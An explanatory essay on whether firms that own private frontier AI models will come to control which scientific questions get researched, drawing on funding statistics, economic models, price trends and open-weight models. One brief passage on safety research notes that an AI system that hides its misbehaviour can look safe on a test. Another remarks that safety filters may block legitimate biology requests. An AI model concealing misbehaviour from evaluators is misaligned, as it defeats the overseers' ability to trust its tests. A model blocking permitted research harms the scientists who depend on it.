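# Who decides which scientific questions get asked once research runs on private models

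## How scientific questions get chosen, and where private models enter

Priority-setting in science means deciding which questions receive people, money, instruments and computing power. In most countries no single body does it. Ministries, funding agencies, companies, universities, charitable foundations and individual researchers each decide a part, using different criteria. A defence ministry, for example, wants different things from a cancer charity. None of them needs the others' permission, so under this plural priority-setting a researcher turned down by one funder can try another.

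AI systems now do a growing share of research. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and they come from a few firms, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model is private if the firm keeps the weights to itself, even if it sells access to the model. An internal model is a private model that the firm uses itself and has not released to customers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run the model on their own machines.

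Training and running models takes compute, or processing capacity, usually counted in specialised chips or chip-hours. Large firms have far more of it than universities, and rich universities have more than poor ones, a gap called the compute divide. Governments narrow it a little with public compute, which they pay for or run and allocate to researchers. People disagree about whether owning the strongest models and most of the chips also gives firms control over which questions scientists pursue.

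### The path of a question

Suppose a parasitologist wants to know whether a cheap drug, long out of patent, can cure a parasitic disease that occurs almost only in poor countries. She writes a proposal that explains what others have learned, which experiments she would run and what they would cost. Some questions have already been dropped by this stage, because few researchers spend weeks on a proposal they expect nobody to fund.

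A funding agency sends each proposal to other scientists to score, and a panel then ranks the proposals. The agency funds the highest-ranked ones until the money runs out. Politicians and agency heads have already decided how much money there is and what it is for, and the panel has no say in that. The British government allotted £38.6 billion to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder, for the four financial years from 2026. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* lists the three headings that the government set: curiosity-driven research, government and societal priorities, and innovative companies. In the United States, the federal government committed $194 billion to research and development (R&D) in fiscal year 2024. Half of it came from the Department of Defense and a quarter from the health department, according to the government's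 National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES).

Once she has a grant, she still needs time on equipment, which a committee or a facility manager allocates. That time is already scarce. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes many scientists as struggling to get enough time in facilities to run their experiments. Finally, colleagues judge the result. Journal referees review it, and then other scientists build on it, try to repeat it or ignore it, which affects her next proposal's chances.

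Patients in poor countries have had almost no part in choosing scientific questions. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that the public should deliberate about research priorities, and concede that current practice falls short of that ideal.

### Who pays

Money is the easiest part of priority-setting to measure. Official statistics follow an international manual that splits R&D into three types, which NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) defines. Basic research seeks new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. The parasitologist's drug study is applied research, while a study of how the parasite hides from the immune system could count as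 basic.

The United States spent an estimated $993 billion on R&D in 2024, including about $145 billion on basic research (NCSES, *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*). Business funded three-quarters of all R&D but only a third of basic research (NCSES, *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World*, 2026). The federal government is still the largest funder of basic research, at $58.8 billion, or 40.6% (Cobb, *NSB Report on U.S. Science and Engineering Released Amid Dismissals*, 2026). The United Kingdom spent £79.4 billion on R&D in 2024 (Office for National Statistics, *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK*, 2026). Feather and Young (2026) break that total down by funder in *Overall R&D investment increased in cash and real terms in 2024*.

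| Who pays (2024) | US, all R&D | US, basic research | UK, all R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 75% | 34% | 57% |
| Government | 19% federal, under 1% state and local | 41% federal | about 31%, together with overseas funders |
| Universities | 3% | about 25%, together with nonprofits and state and local government | 9% |
| Nonprofits, including foundations | 3% | in the row above | 2% |

The UK has no equally clear figure for basic research. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *UK value capture from innovation* (2025) notes that the method UK universities use to cost their research does not collect disaggregated spending data. Japan publishes a breakdown by who does the research, which may differ from who pays for it. In fiscal year 2024, Japanese universities spent 53% of their R&D money in the natural sciences and engineering on basic research, while companies spent 78% of theirs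 on development, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan.

Companies already choose many scientific questions, in the sense that they pay for the work, and most of those questions concern their own products. NCSES reports that about 99% of US business R&D funding in 2024 supported work inside the business sector, and that businesses carried out 91% of the country's experimental development. Universities get little of their research money from business. In fiscal year 2024 the federal government covered 55% of their R&D spending, their own funds 26%, nonprofits 6% and businesses 5%. The AAU, an association of research universities and so an interested party, argues that market incentives steer private money towards applied research and development because the route to a return is clearer there. An unpatented drug for patients who can't pay, for example, offers almost no prospect of a return.

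Even so, the business share of US funding for basic research rose from 19% to 34% between 2000 and 2024, while the federal share fell from 58% to 40%, according to NCSES. The business figure is less certain because NCSES uses survey answers to split federal funding between types of research, but uses a model to estimate the split for everyone else. The rise of 15 percentage points is probably too large to be an artefact of the model, though its exact size is uncertain.

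### What automated research can do

In automated research, AI systems do most of the work between a question and a result. How much they can do depends on the stage. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which covers research on AI itself, distinguishes four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. A laboratory might use a model only to generate hypotheses, or it might hand all four stages to a team of AI systems.

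Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which works mainly on ideas, is an agent, meaning a language model with a goal and the tools to pursue it. It directs subagents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, but had not yet published the answer when Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist in 2024. Within two days it returned five explanations and ranked the team's own first. At Stanford, Gary Peltz was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. The company chose these success stories, and one involved only a handful of drugs, so they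 don't show how often the system fails. In both cases, a scientist brought the question to Co-Scientist.

In Google DeepMind's view, agents have made ideas easy to generate, but testing them is still slow because cells need time to grow and reactions need time to finish. Testing is much less of a constraint in mathematics and computer science, where a computer can often check the answer, and somewhat less of one in AI research, where experiments run on chips.

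AI systems can also help decide which experiments to run. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance. The systems sometimes predicted better than human experts. A laboratory with a good forecast can use its compute on the more promising idea first.

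Such a forecast is about how to reach a goal, here a higher benchmark score. If a laboratory wants a model that writes better code, an AI system might pick the training method to try first, but whether better code is worth the effort is a separate question.

Looking for a cheap cure for the parasite is a choice of question, while testing the drug in cells before mice, or trying one dose before another, is a choice of method. Heidari and Mohseni propose that human institutions and the communities that research affects keep authority over its goals, priorities and uses, that researchers keep authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations, and that neither kind of authority passes to AI. They admit that the boundary is blurred. For example, how much evidence is enough before doctors use a drug depends on how bad a mistake would be, and for whom, even though it looks like a technical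 matter.

Rankings blur it further. If a model scores a thousand possible experiments, a laboratory has time for ten, and none of the top ten involves the parasite, the question is dropped although nobody decided against it. Google DeepMind raises the same problem on a larger scale, suggesting that agents might one day propose the leading hypotheses for a whole field, with expensive plans for testing them, and that governments would have to work out how to fit these proposals into national funding.

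### Where the owner of a private model comes in

The owner of a private model can influence which scientific questions get asked through four decisions: what to train and grade the model on, what to use its own compute for, who may use the model and for what, and which results to publish. Any of these decisions can have this effect without the owner intending it.

The owner of a private model first influences which questions get asked when it trains and grades the model. Google DeepMind explains that agents are particularly good at writing code because there is an enormous amount of code to learn from and a computer can usually check whether it works. A field with few papers and slow experiments has neither advantage, and the owner can choose whether to make up some of the difference by paying for data and tests. Standard tests also have gaps. Chan and colleagues find that current benchmarks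 for AI research mostly cover software engineering and neglect generating and ranking ideas. If a firm trains and grades its model on cancer and hardly at all on parasites, parasitologists get weak suggestions, and a student choosing between the two fields may well pick cancer.

A firm can also use its own compute to put an internal model to work on a scientific problem. It then proposes the question, reviews the proposal and allocates the compute itself, as OpenAI did for its mathematics releases of 2026. It could run a thousand copies of its model for a month on the parasite drug, or on a better battery, without having to persuade any outside reviewer. Industrial laboratories have always worked on questions their owners chose, so the new element is the range of fields that one general model can enter. Outsiders know little about how firms divide their compute. Chan and colleagues want AI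 companies to track how compute is distributed within their AI research, and governments to set up confidential reporting of it.

Access matters most to scientists outside the company that owns the model. The owner sets the price and terms of use and decides who gets early access. Some companies also give selected researchers free or cheap use of models or compute. Google DeepMind offers independent scientists both Co-Scientist and money for laboratory experiments to test the tool's hypotheses, so the company also acts as a grant-maker. Safety rules affect access too, and they are likely to hinder some research in biology. A filter meant to stop people from growing dangerous microbes might also block a parasitologist's request for help planning her cultures, while a competitor with special clearance could still get that help. How much this hinders her depends on whether another company's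 model, or an open-weight one, would do the job nearly as well.

Publication affects which questions get asked next, because scientists choose their questions partly from what they have read. University researchers also leave failed experiments unpublished, but a firm has further reasons to stay silent, such as a product it hopes to sell or a method it does not want rivals to copy. If a firm uses its internal model to find that the cheap drug cannot cure the disease and tells nobody, the parasitologist may spend her whole grant rediscovering this.

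## The case that firms owning the compute will choose the questions

Critics of corporate research expect the owners of private models to favour profitable questions, and doubt that anyone else will have the means to pursue the rest. Chesterman and Loy, both at the National University of Singapore, make this case at length in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They worry mainly about what universities will be for once companies lead research.

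Chesterman and Loy argue that as more fields come to rely on AI, research in them needs data, engineers and compute that few universities can afford. In 2021 Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government allotted to all non-defence academic research on AI. Companies also have to choose between projects, and research on rare diseases, on adapting to climate change over decades, or on languages with little digital text usually lacks the obvious business case of a system that sells more advertising or streamlines deliveries. Chesterman and Loy accept that companies do some of this work, but expect it to lose out to more profitable projects. Universities ought to take up the neglected questions, but the same shortage of resources that moved AI research into companies now holds them back.

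Chesterman and Loy distinguish today's AI companies from earlier corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs, which belonged to the American telephone company AT&T and contributed to at least nine Nobel Prizes. They argue that prize-winning industrial research almost always involved academic partners and drew on publicly funded basic science, whereas universities cannot get today's proprietary data and compute on comparable terms. Their evidence that topics have already shifted comes from AI safety, where companies mostly study how to align and test models before release and give less support to work on problems that appear in use, such as bias. This is narrow evidence about science in general, since AI firms have a more direct stake in AI safety than in botany or climate science.

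Researchers can abandon a question without anyone forbidding it. *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research* (Varma, 2026) describes "control not through prohibition, but through design", in which salaries, careers and prestige go to people who work on what companies want. Ambika Varma, who works with the anti-corruption group Transparency International, contrasts AI for drug discovery with research on how proteins behave in ecosystems. AstraZeneca signed a single drug-discovery partnership worth $555 million, while Varma says the ecological work gets far less, though she gives no total for it. Drugs also attracted more money than ecology long before AI, so the example shows that funding favors commercial work, but not that AI has made this worse.

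Chan and colleagues raise a different possibility. If AI systems replace most researchers at AI companies, a handful of people could end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities with few checks on them. The same reasoning would apply to the choice of scientific questions. If a laboratory went from a hundred scientists to five scientists and a thousand copies of a model, it would have ninety-five fewer people who could argue for a neglected question or work on it quietly on the side.

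### Knowledge that a firm cannot sell

The economic case dates back to at least 1959, when the American economist Richard Nelson argued that companies spend too little on basic research because much of the benefit goes to others. A basic finding often makes possible many inventions that are hard to predict, so the company that paid for it is unlikely to profit from them all. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* (2006), Nelson stood by most of this but conceded that some basic results have turned out to be patentable.

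Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) extended the argument to invention in general. Suppose a company finds, after expensive tests, that a certain metal resists heat. Everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance benefits, and so does a rival who is prompted to test related metals. No workable patent law could make them all pay. Selling the information privately is also difficult, because a buyer cannot judge its value without seeing it, and then has no reason to pay. Even if the company can charge, any price excludes people who would have benefited, although supplying one more user would cost almost nothing.

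Suppose a finding costs $20 million and is worth $100 million to the world, of which the company that makes it can capture $10 million. Society would gain a net $80 million from the research, but the company would lose $10 million, so it would do something else. For the parasitologist's unpatented drug, the company's share would be close to zero.

Arrow also argued that firms avoid risky research because nobody can insure a project against failure without weakening the incentive to succeed. He thought a big corporation could partly solve this by running many small projects and letting the successes pay for the failures. A large AI company that can run thousands of automated projects at once fits that description well. It could also use more of its unpublished findings itself if the same general model worked on drugs, materials and software. Owning a private model might therefore lead a firm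 to do more research than Arrow would have predicted, and give it more reason to keep the results secret.

### Answers that arrive too late

A company may neglect a question because the research would take too long, even if it could patent the result. A US patent lasts 20 years, and in many industries companies file at discovery, so every year a drug spends in trials shortens the period of monopoly prices. Managers may also care less about distant profits than society does. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, tried to measure the effect, which is hard because there is no record of research that nobody did.

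Neglected research is easier to identify in cancer because doctors classify cancers by organ and by how far the disease has spread, which gives a list of patient groups that researchers could study. Regulators usually want proof that a cancer drug lengthens life, and proof takes longer when patients live longer anyway, so survival rates indicate how long a trial will last. Of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, a biotechnology company paid for the three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year trial in patients whose cancer was still localised.

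Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant organs, which about 10% of patients survive for five years, and about 6,000 for localised cancers, which about 70% survive that long. Only around 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average, or about 11% fewer after adjusting for the number of patients.

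Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers might get fewer trials because they are scientifically harder or because patients want the drugs less. They looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators often accept a quicker measure than survival, such as blood cell counts. These blood cancers had more than twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number did not fall as survival rose. Among the deadliest cancers, where the quicker measure saves little time, there was no such difference, so blood cancers are unlikely to be simply easier to study.

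A public funder should also prefer a quick answer to a slow one, other things being equal, so Budish and colleagues compared publicly and privately funded trials. Where the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and roughly 13% fewer privately funded ones. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor received public money. They also found that, of the six cancer-prevention drugs US regulators had approved, four relied on a quicker measure than cancer itself and two relied on publicly funded trials.

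"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research? Evidence from Cancer Clinical Trials" estimates that US patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because trials take so long, a loss of $89 billion at $100,000 a year. The estimate assumes that trials for other cancers could have been as quick as those for blood cancers. It therefore includes the benefit that public funders would also get from faster answers, and overstates the loss due to companies' impatience or to patents. The study cannot separate those two causes, and the trial registry doesn't list a sponsor for about half the trials. The comparison with blood cancers still gives good reason to believe that researchers pass over feasible questions because the answers are slow, and that companies do this more than public funders.

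### Who should direct a scientist

Nelson and Arrow explain why research needs a subsidy, but a government could give that subsidy to companies. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, offer a reason to pay universities instead. In their model, a university lets scientists choose what to work on and how, while a company tells them. Scientists like to choose, so universities can hire them for less. Companies pay more but can keep everyone working towards a product. Aghion and colleagues cite an earlier study of biologists with several job offers, which found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less.

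In the model, an idea passes through a series of stages and yields a product worth V only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or follow some other interest, which does nothing for the product. The scientist prefers the practical approach with probability α. A university pays a wage R and accepts the scientist's choice, so its chance of success at each stage is α × p. A company always requires the practical approach. Scientists who would prefer the other approach dislike this as much as losing z in pay, so the company has to pay R + (1 − α) × z.

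At the last stage, the company can expect pV − R − (1 − α)z and the university αpV − R. The company does better if (1 − α)pV is greater than (1 − α)z, which simplifies to:

**pV > z**

At an earlier stage, success only allows the research to continue to the next stage. The condition then becomes pΠ > z, where Π (capital pi), the value of having reached the next stage, replaces the value of the product. Π is smaller the further away the product is, because more can still go wrong and more wages must still be paid. Research should therefore start in a university, move to a company once pΠ exceeds z, and never move back.

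Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that needs ten successful stages and would then be worth $10 billion, with scientists who cost $100,000 a year in a university and $200,000 in a company. A full calculation needs further assumptions, which here are that each stage takes a team of 30 scientists one year, that the practical approach has an even chance of success, and that the team would choose that approach unprompted 80% of the time. The $100,000 of extra pay then implies a z of $500,000 per scientist, or $15 million for the team. Working backwards from the tenth stage gives the value of each earlier one.

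| | First stage | Tenth stage |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success | $7.8 million | $10 billion |
| Company's expected gain (50% chance, $6 million in pay) | −$2.1 million | $4,994 million |
| University's expected gain (40% chance, $3 million in pay) | $0.1 million | $3,997 million |
| Is pΠ (or pV) greater than z? | No: $3.9 million against $15 million | Yes: $5,000 million against $15 million |

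At the tenth stage, the extra pay is tiny compared with the prize, so it makes sense for a manager to keep the whole team on the drug. At the first stage, a company would lose money and drop the idea, while a university would make a small gain. With these figures, the best time to hand the idea from the university to a company is after the second stage. A company might buy it too early, because it could already make a profit at the second stage, though less than the university would gain.

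Another version of the model, in which a scientist who strays from a project may open a new line of research, bears more directly on which questions get asked. Suppose a patented idea could lead to an applied project two stages from a product or to a more basic one five stages away. The basic project might be more valuable at university wages but lose money at company wages. A company that owns the patent would then put everyone on the applied project. In support, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 companies with venture capital, only one of which changed its core business as it grew, though they admit that this is not a sharp test.

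### When the researcher is a model

Aghion and colleagues wrote in 2008 about human scientists, so applying their model to AI goes a short step beyond the paper. An AI system needs no wage and accepts any direction, so z falls to zero and a compute bill replaces the pay. Letting the researcher choose then saves no money at any stage, and the condition pΠ > z becomes pΠ > 0, which holds at every stage of any project worth finishing. This is consistent with the published model, in which a smaller z makes an earlier move to the private sector optimal.

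In the drug example, suppose that AI systems do all ten stages and that the compute for each costs $3 million, the same as the university's payroll. A company that started at the first stage could then expect to gain about $3.8 million, where before it would have expected to lose $2.1 million. This gives it a reason to do early research that it would have left to universities.

More early research is good for science, but scientists may lose their say in it. In the original model, a funder who cares only about results still lets scientists choose their questions, because scientists will work for less if they have that freedom. A funder, whether a ministry or a company, loses that reason if it can get obedient researchers for the same price. Supervision probably gets easier too. Managers sometimes leave scientists alone because it takes effort to learn enough to direct them. Aghion and colleagues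 use this to explain why companies such as 3M and Google let some employees spend a day a week on their own research. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that people would not accept.

The extension also depends on companies keeping a lead over universities in models, compute, or both. A university with an equally good model and enough compute would have the same cheap labour, and its scientists would still pick the questions.

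A company with cheap researchers might also pursue basic questions, because a basic project that lost money at company wages might be profitable at compute prices. The company could then run it alongside its applied work. If chips are plentiful, a company can afford to pursue almost anything with a reasonable chance of paying off. But if they are scarce, using them on a basic project costs the company whatever they would have earned elsewhere, for example from paying customers, and Chesterman and Loy's point about competition inside the firm applies in full.

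Cheap labour also doesn't help when there is no payoff to capture. Aghion and colleagues assume that whoever owns an idea can claim its whole value at any stage. That assumption is false for the unpatented parasite drug, so an AI system that works for next to nothing only reduces the company's loss.

### Questions that a computer can check

AI systems also make some questions much easier to answer than others. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey by researchers from universities and companies including Stanford and Microsoft, finds that automation is most credible where outputs are "structured, executable, and rapidly verifiable", as in mathematics and computer science. Automation lags in laboratory biology, medicine and the social sciences, where evidence comes in many forms and someone has to take responsibility for the conclusions. The survey takes no position on whether companies will come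 to control the scientific agenda, but its findings give pessimists a reason to expect that a company wanting many results from its compute will start with questions whose answers a computer can check.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an agent that searches for the best solution to a problem. The user has to write the problem as code and supply a way of scoring solutions. AlphaEvolve then generates candidates, keeps the highest-scoring ones, varies them and repeats the process without supervision. It has helped to design Google's chips and solve open mathematical problems. When the problem is to find a new catalyst, though, someone still has to make the highest-scoring candidate and measure what it does.

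Cheaper AI could push companies toward questions whose answers a computer can check. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one idea in a hundred is right in both mathematics and biology, and that an AI system produces ideas for $100 each. In mathematics, a computer checks each idea for almost nothing, so a correct answer costs about $10,000. In biology, each idea also needs a $10,000 experiment, so a correct answer costs about $1,010,000, or 101 times as much. If the price of an idea fell to $10, a correct answer would cost about $1,000 in mathematics and $1,001,000 in biology, or 1,001 times as much. Biology would be slightly cheaper than before, but a company looking for the most results per dollar would have a much stronger reason to choose mathematics.

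Better ideas would counteract this pull. If one in ten of the system's biology ideas were right, the biological answer would cost only about $100,000. Companies are also trying to make experiments cheaper. Google DeepMind says that it, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in automated laboratories, but that these suit only some fields, are expensive to build and are at an early stage. A company might also prefer one valuable drug to a thousand theorems it can't sell, so the pull is strongest between questions of similar commercial value.

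Automation can favour some questions over others even within a single field. Chan and colleagues suggest that it may speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on AI safety, because safety is harder to measure. For example, a system that hides its misbehaviour can look safe on a test. A laboratory that pursued whatever its agents made measurable progress on would drift away from safety research.

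The best evidence that quick checking attracts research predates current AI systems and comes from Budish and colleagues' study of blood cancers. In their figures, slow answers also deter public funders, though less than companies, which suggests that ownership explains only part of the effect. A public laboratory with the same AI systems would probably also favour questions whose answers can be checked quickly, though less strongly than a company would.

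### Whether competition would spread the choice

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are rivals, and they may not all want the same questions answered. Google DeepMind, for example, has set up a biology laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London. If one company ignores a promising field, another can build a reputation in it. With enough competitors, the choice of questions might be spread across many organisations, even if all of them were private.

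Pessimists reply that the rivals court the same customers and test their systems on the same benchmarks. Varma reports that companies building large language models attracted nearly $34 billion of investment in 2024, far more than companies applying AI to healthcare, education or robotics. According to *AutoResearch AI*, benchmarks increasingly shape how developers build and compare research systems. A company whose system does badly on a popular benchmark may lose customers, even if parasitologists would find the system very useful. Benchmarks also work best when answers are quick to mark, so they reinforce the preference for checkable questions. None of this proves that companies' scientific interests have converged. Bibliometric studies, which count and classify publications, are a better test of that than investment totals.

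How much competition helps depends on the question. Carmakers, phone makers and electricity companies would all pay for a better battery. Several AI companies might work on one, probably with different chemistries, and if one gave up, the others would still have good reason to continue. But if no company can make money from a cure for a parasitic disease, ten competitors have the same reason to turn it down as one company would. Diverse research priorities require many decision-makers who also use different criteria, and companies that compete for revenue share an important criterion.

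Firms do sometimes support research for reasons other than direct profit. Google DeepMind's funding for independent scientists' experiments may lead to work with no commercial value, and a company might cure a neglected disease for its reputation. But researchers who depend on such generosity have little protection if it ends. Chesterman and Loy make the same point about scientists in poorer universities, who often use free versions of commercial models that a company can restrict or withdraw at any time.

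Chesterman and Loy also describe an alternative. Masakhane is a grassroots network that builds tools for African languages, which large companies have had little commercial reason to serve. Its members collaborate and share their methods openly, so they can choose their own questions without belonging to a large institution. Chesterman and Loy regard such groups as exceptions. Falling AI prices could make them more common if the models they can afford are good enough for their questions.

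## The case that cheap and open models spread the choice

Optimists expect strong models to become so cheap, and copies of them so common, that no owner can decide what scientists ask. In their view, a parasitologist needs only a model that is good enough to help, at a price her grant can cover, and doesn't have to convince an AI company that her disease matters. If she downloads the weights, the developer cannot take the model back. Researchers already use cheap models on questions that interest almost nobody else. Companies sometimes take on projects that are too big for these researchers and give away the results.

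### How long a small laboratory has to wait

The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill over three years (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a roughly 13-fold fall in a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 8% of the original cost).

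In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, roughly 725 times less.

At the average rate, a task that costs $13,000 today will cost $1,000 in a year and about $77 in two. A company can afford it now, a university laboratory next year, and a student the year after. The price of a new capability falls faster at first, by about 75-fold a year, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

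Falling prices turn a gap in money into a gap in time. If prices fall by a factor of f each year, and a company has k times a laboratory's budget, the laboratory can afford the company's task after t years, where:

**t = log k / log f**

With f at 13, a laboratory with a hundredth of the company's budget waits 1.8 years, and one with a thousandth waits 2.7. A budget gap ten times as wide therefore adds only eleven months to the wait, which is the best argument that the compute divide matters less than it seems.

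Other estimates of f are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls 5- to 10-fold each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compiled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices only roughly halved each year.

| Laboratory's budget as a share of the company's | Wait if prices fall 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye) | 5-fold (low end of *The Price of Progress*) | 2.1-fold (Zhu) |
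|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.9 years | 1.4 years | 3.2 years |
| One hundredth | 1.8 years | 2.9 years | 6.3 years |
| One thousandth | 2.7 years | 4.3 years | 9.5 years |

Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and newer models use more tokens per task because they reason at length before they answer. But CatalystNeuro, a neuroscience data company, uses measured costs per task in its blog post *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* and finds that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

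A parasitologist with a fixed question cares about the price of the cheapest model that can handle it, not the average price across the market. Roodman and Bye come closer to measuring that price than Zhu does, so it seems more likely to be falling fast than slowly, though the exact rate is uncertain. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the estimate changed by 0.49 log points a year, a large change relative to the total fall of 0.73. Roodman and Bye also rely on benchmarks, and they warn readers not to treat their numbers as exact. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr points out that investors cover heavy losses at AI companies, so part of the fall may reflect a subsidy that could end.

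### Copies that a developer cannot take back

A scientist can pay very little and still depend on one company. OpenAI owns both o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so anyone who got the full 725-fold fall in price was its customer throughout. The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because those companies keep making each level of performance cheaper. If Tabarrok is right, most researchers may stay with private models because they are cheap enough.

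An open-weight model gives more protection. Its developer can stop releasing new versions but cannot delete the copy on a university's server, raise its price or block a topic. If a private model's safety filter blocks the parasitologist's request for help with her cultures, she can turn to an open model. An attacker can do the same, which is why many governments worry about these models.

The best open-weight models in late 2026 come from Chinese companies, and estimates of how far they trail vary by test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between open and private models briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. It also gives ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, had 1,424. By the standard chess rating formula, that modest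 lead means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

Estimates of the lag in months are more useful. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip a year or less behind the frontier. A newer comparison covers only hacking. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the latest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was five months older. Together, these suggest that open models are about five months to a year behind the private models that companies have announced. The lag behind companies' internal models is longer. It may also be longer for designing experiments, a skill that neither chat ratings nor hacking tests measure well.

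The Zhipu comparison appears in a November 2026 report by Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They find that American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one.

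Two companies picked models, adapted them to their own purposes and used them without asking the developers. Garbarino and Moolenaar regard this as a security risk, but it also supports the optimists' case, because a university could do the same. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) quotes a July letter to DoorDash in which the chairmen acknowledged that open models offer an alternative to relying on a few proprietary ones.

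Their report also shows why new open models could stop appearing. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and depend on state investors and subsidised compute. The chairmen say much of these developers' progress comes from distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If that is correct, progress in the best open models depends partly on private ones, and American companies could widen the gap by blocking distillation.

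Governments can also restrict the use of a model that its developer cannot recall. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. They want to bar the models from federal contract work, which could affect university laboratories that do such work. They also want the United States to build its own open models.

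A downloaded model will be as useful to the parasitologist in 2028 as it is now if she is still allowed to use it, whatever else the US and Chinese governments do. But if new open models stop being released, she will fall further behind anyone who has a newer private model. Switching models can also be slow. DoorDash estimates that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

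### A question that three students turned down

The mathematician Robert Lipshitz has shown what one person can do with a cheap private model. He studies knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. He and two colleagues had built an algebraic structure called a local equivalence group, which helps to show that certain knots are not the edge of a smooth disc in four-dimensional space. They knew little about the group's structure, including whether it contained torsion, meaning elements that cancel out when combined with themselves enough times, as two half-turns bring a wheel back to its starting position.

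Lipshitz (2026) explains in *On Khovanov local equivalence groups* that he suggested the torsion problem to at least three graduate students. None was interested, "and rightly so", because the answer might have no consequences for knots and the methods seemed too elementary to excite other mathematicians. He was too busy with other projects to work on it seriously. He thought it was ethical to give an AI system a question that was of some interest but not interesting enough to justify a person's time.

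Lipshitz had a $20-a-month subscription to Anthropic's Claude. He started in the summer of 2026 with Fable 5 and exchanged several hundred messages with Claude models over the project. When one model got stuck and suggested stopping, Lipshitz replied that research often goes like this and asked it to try the one remaining step. A few messages later it had the proof. The models found infinitely many independent torsion elements. They also found at least six new ways to assign a whole number to a knot, all independent of the established ones he compared them with.

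The project never used more than half of his weekly allowance, and he writes that any mathematician at a university in the developed world could afford it. He also spent 50 to 100 hours rewriting the paper and checking the proofs by hand. At an assumed $100 an hour, that work comes to $5,000 to $10,000, compared with about $100 for five months of the subscription, so even a free model would hardly have changed the total.

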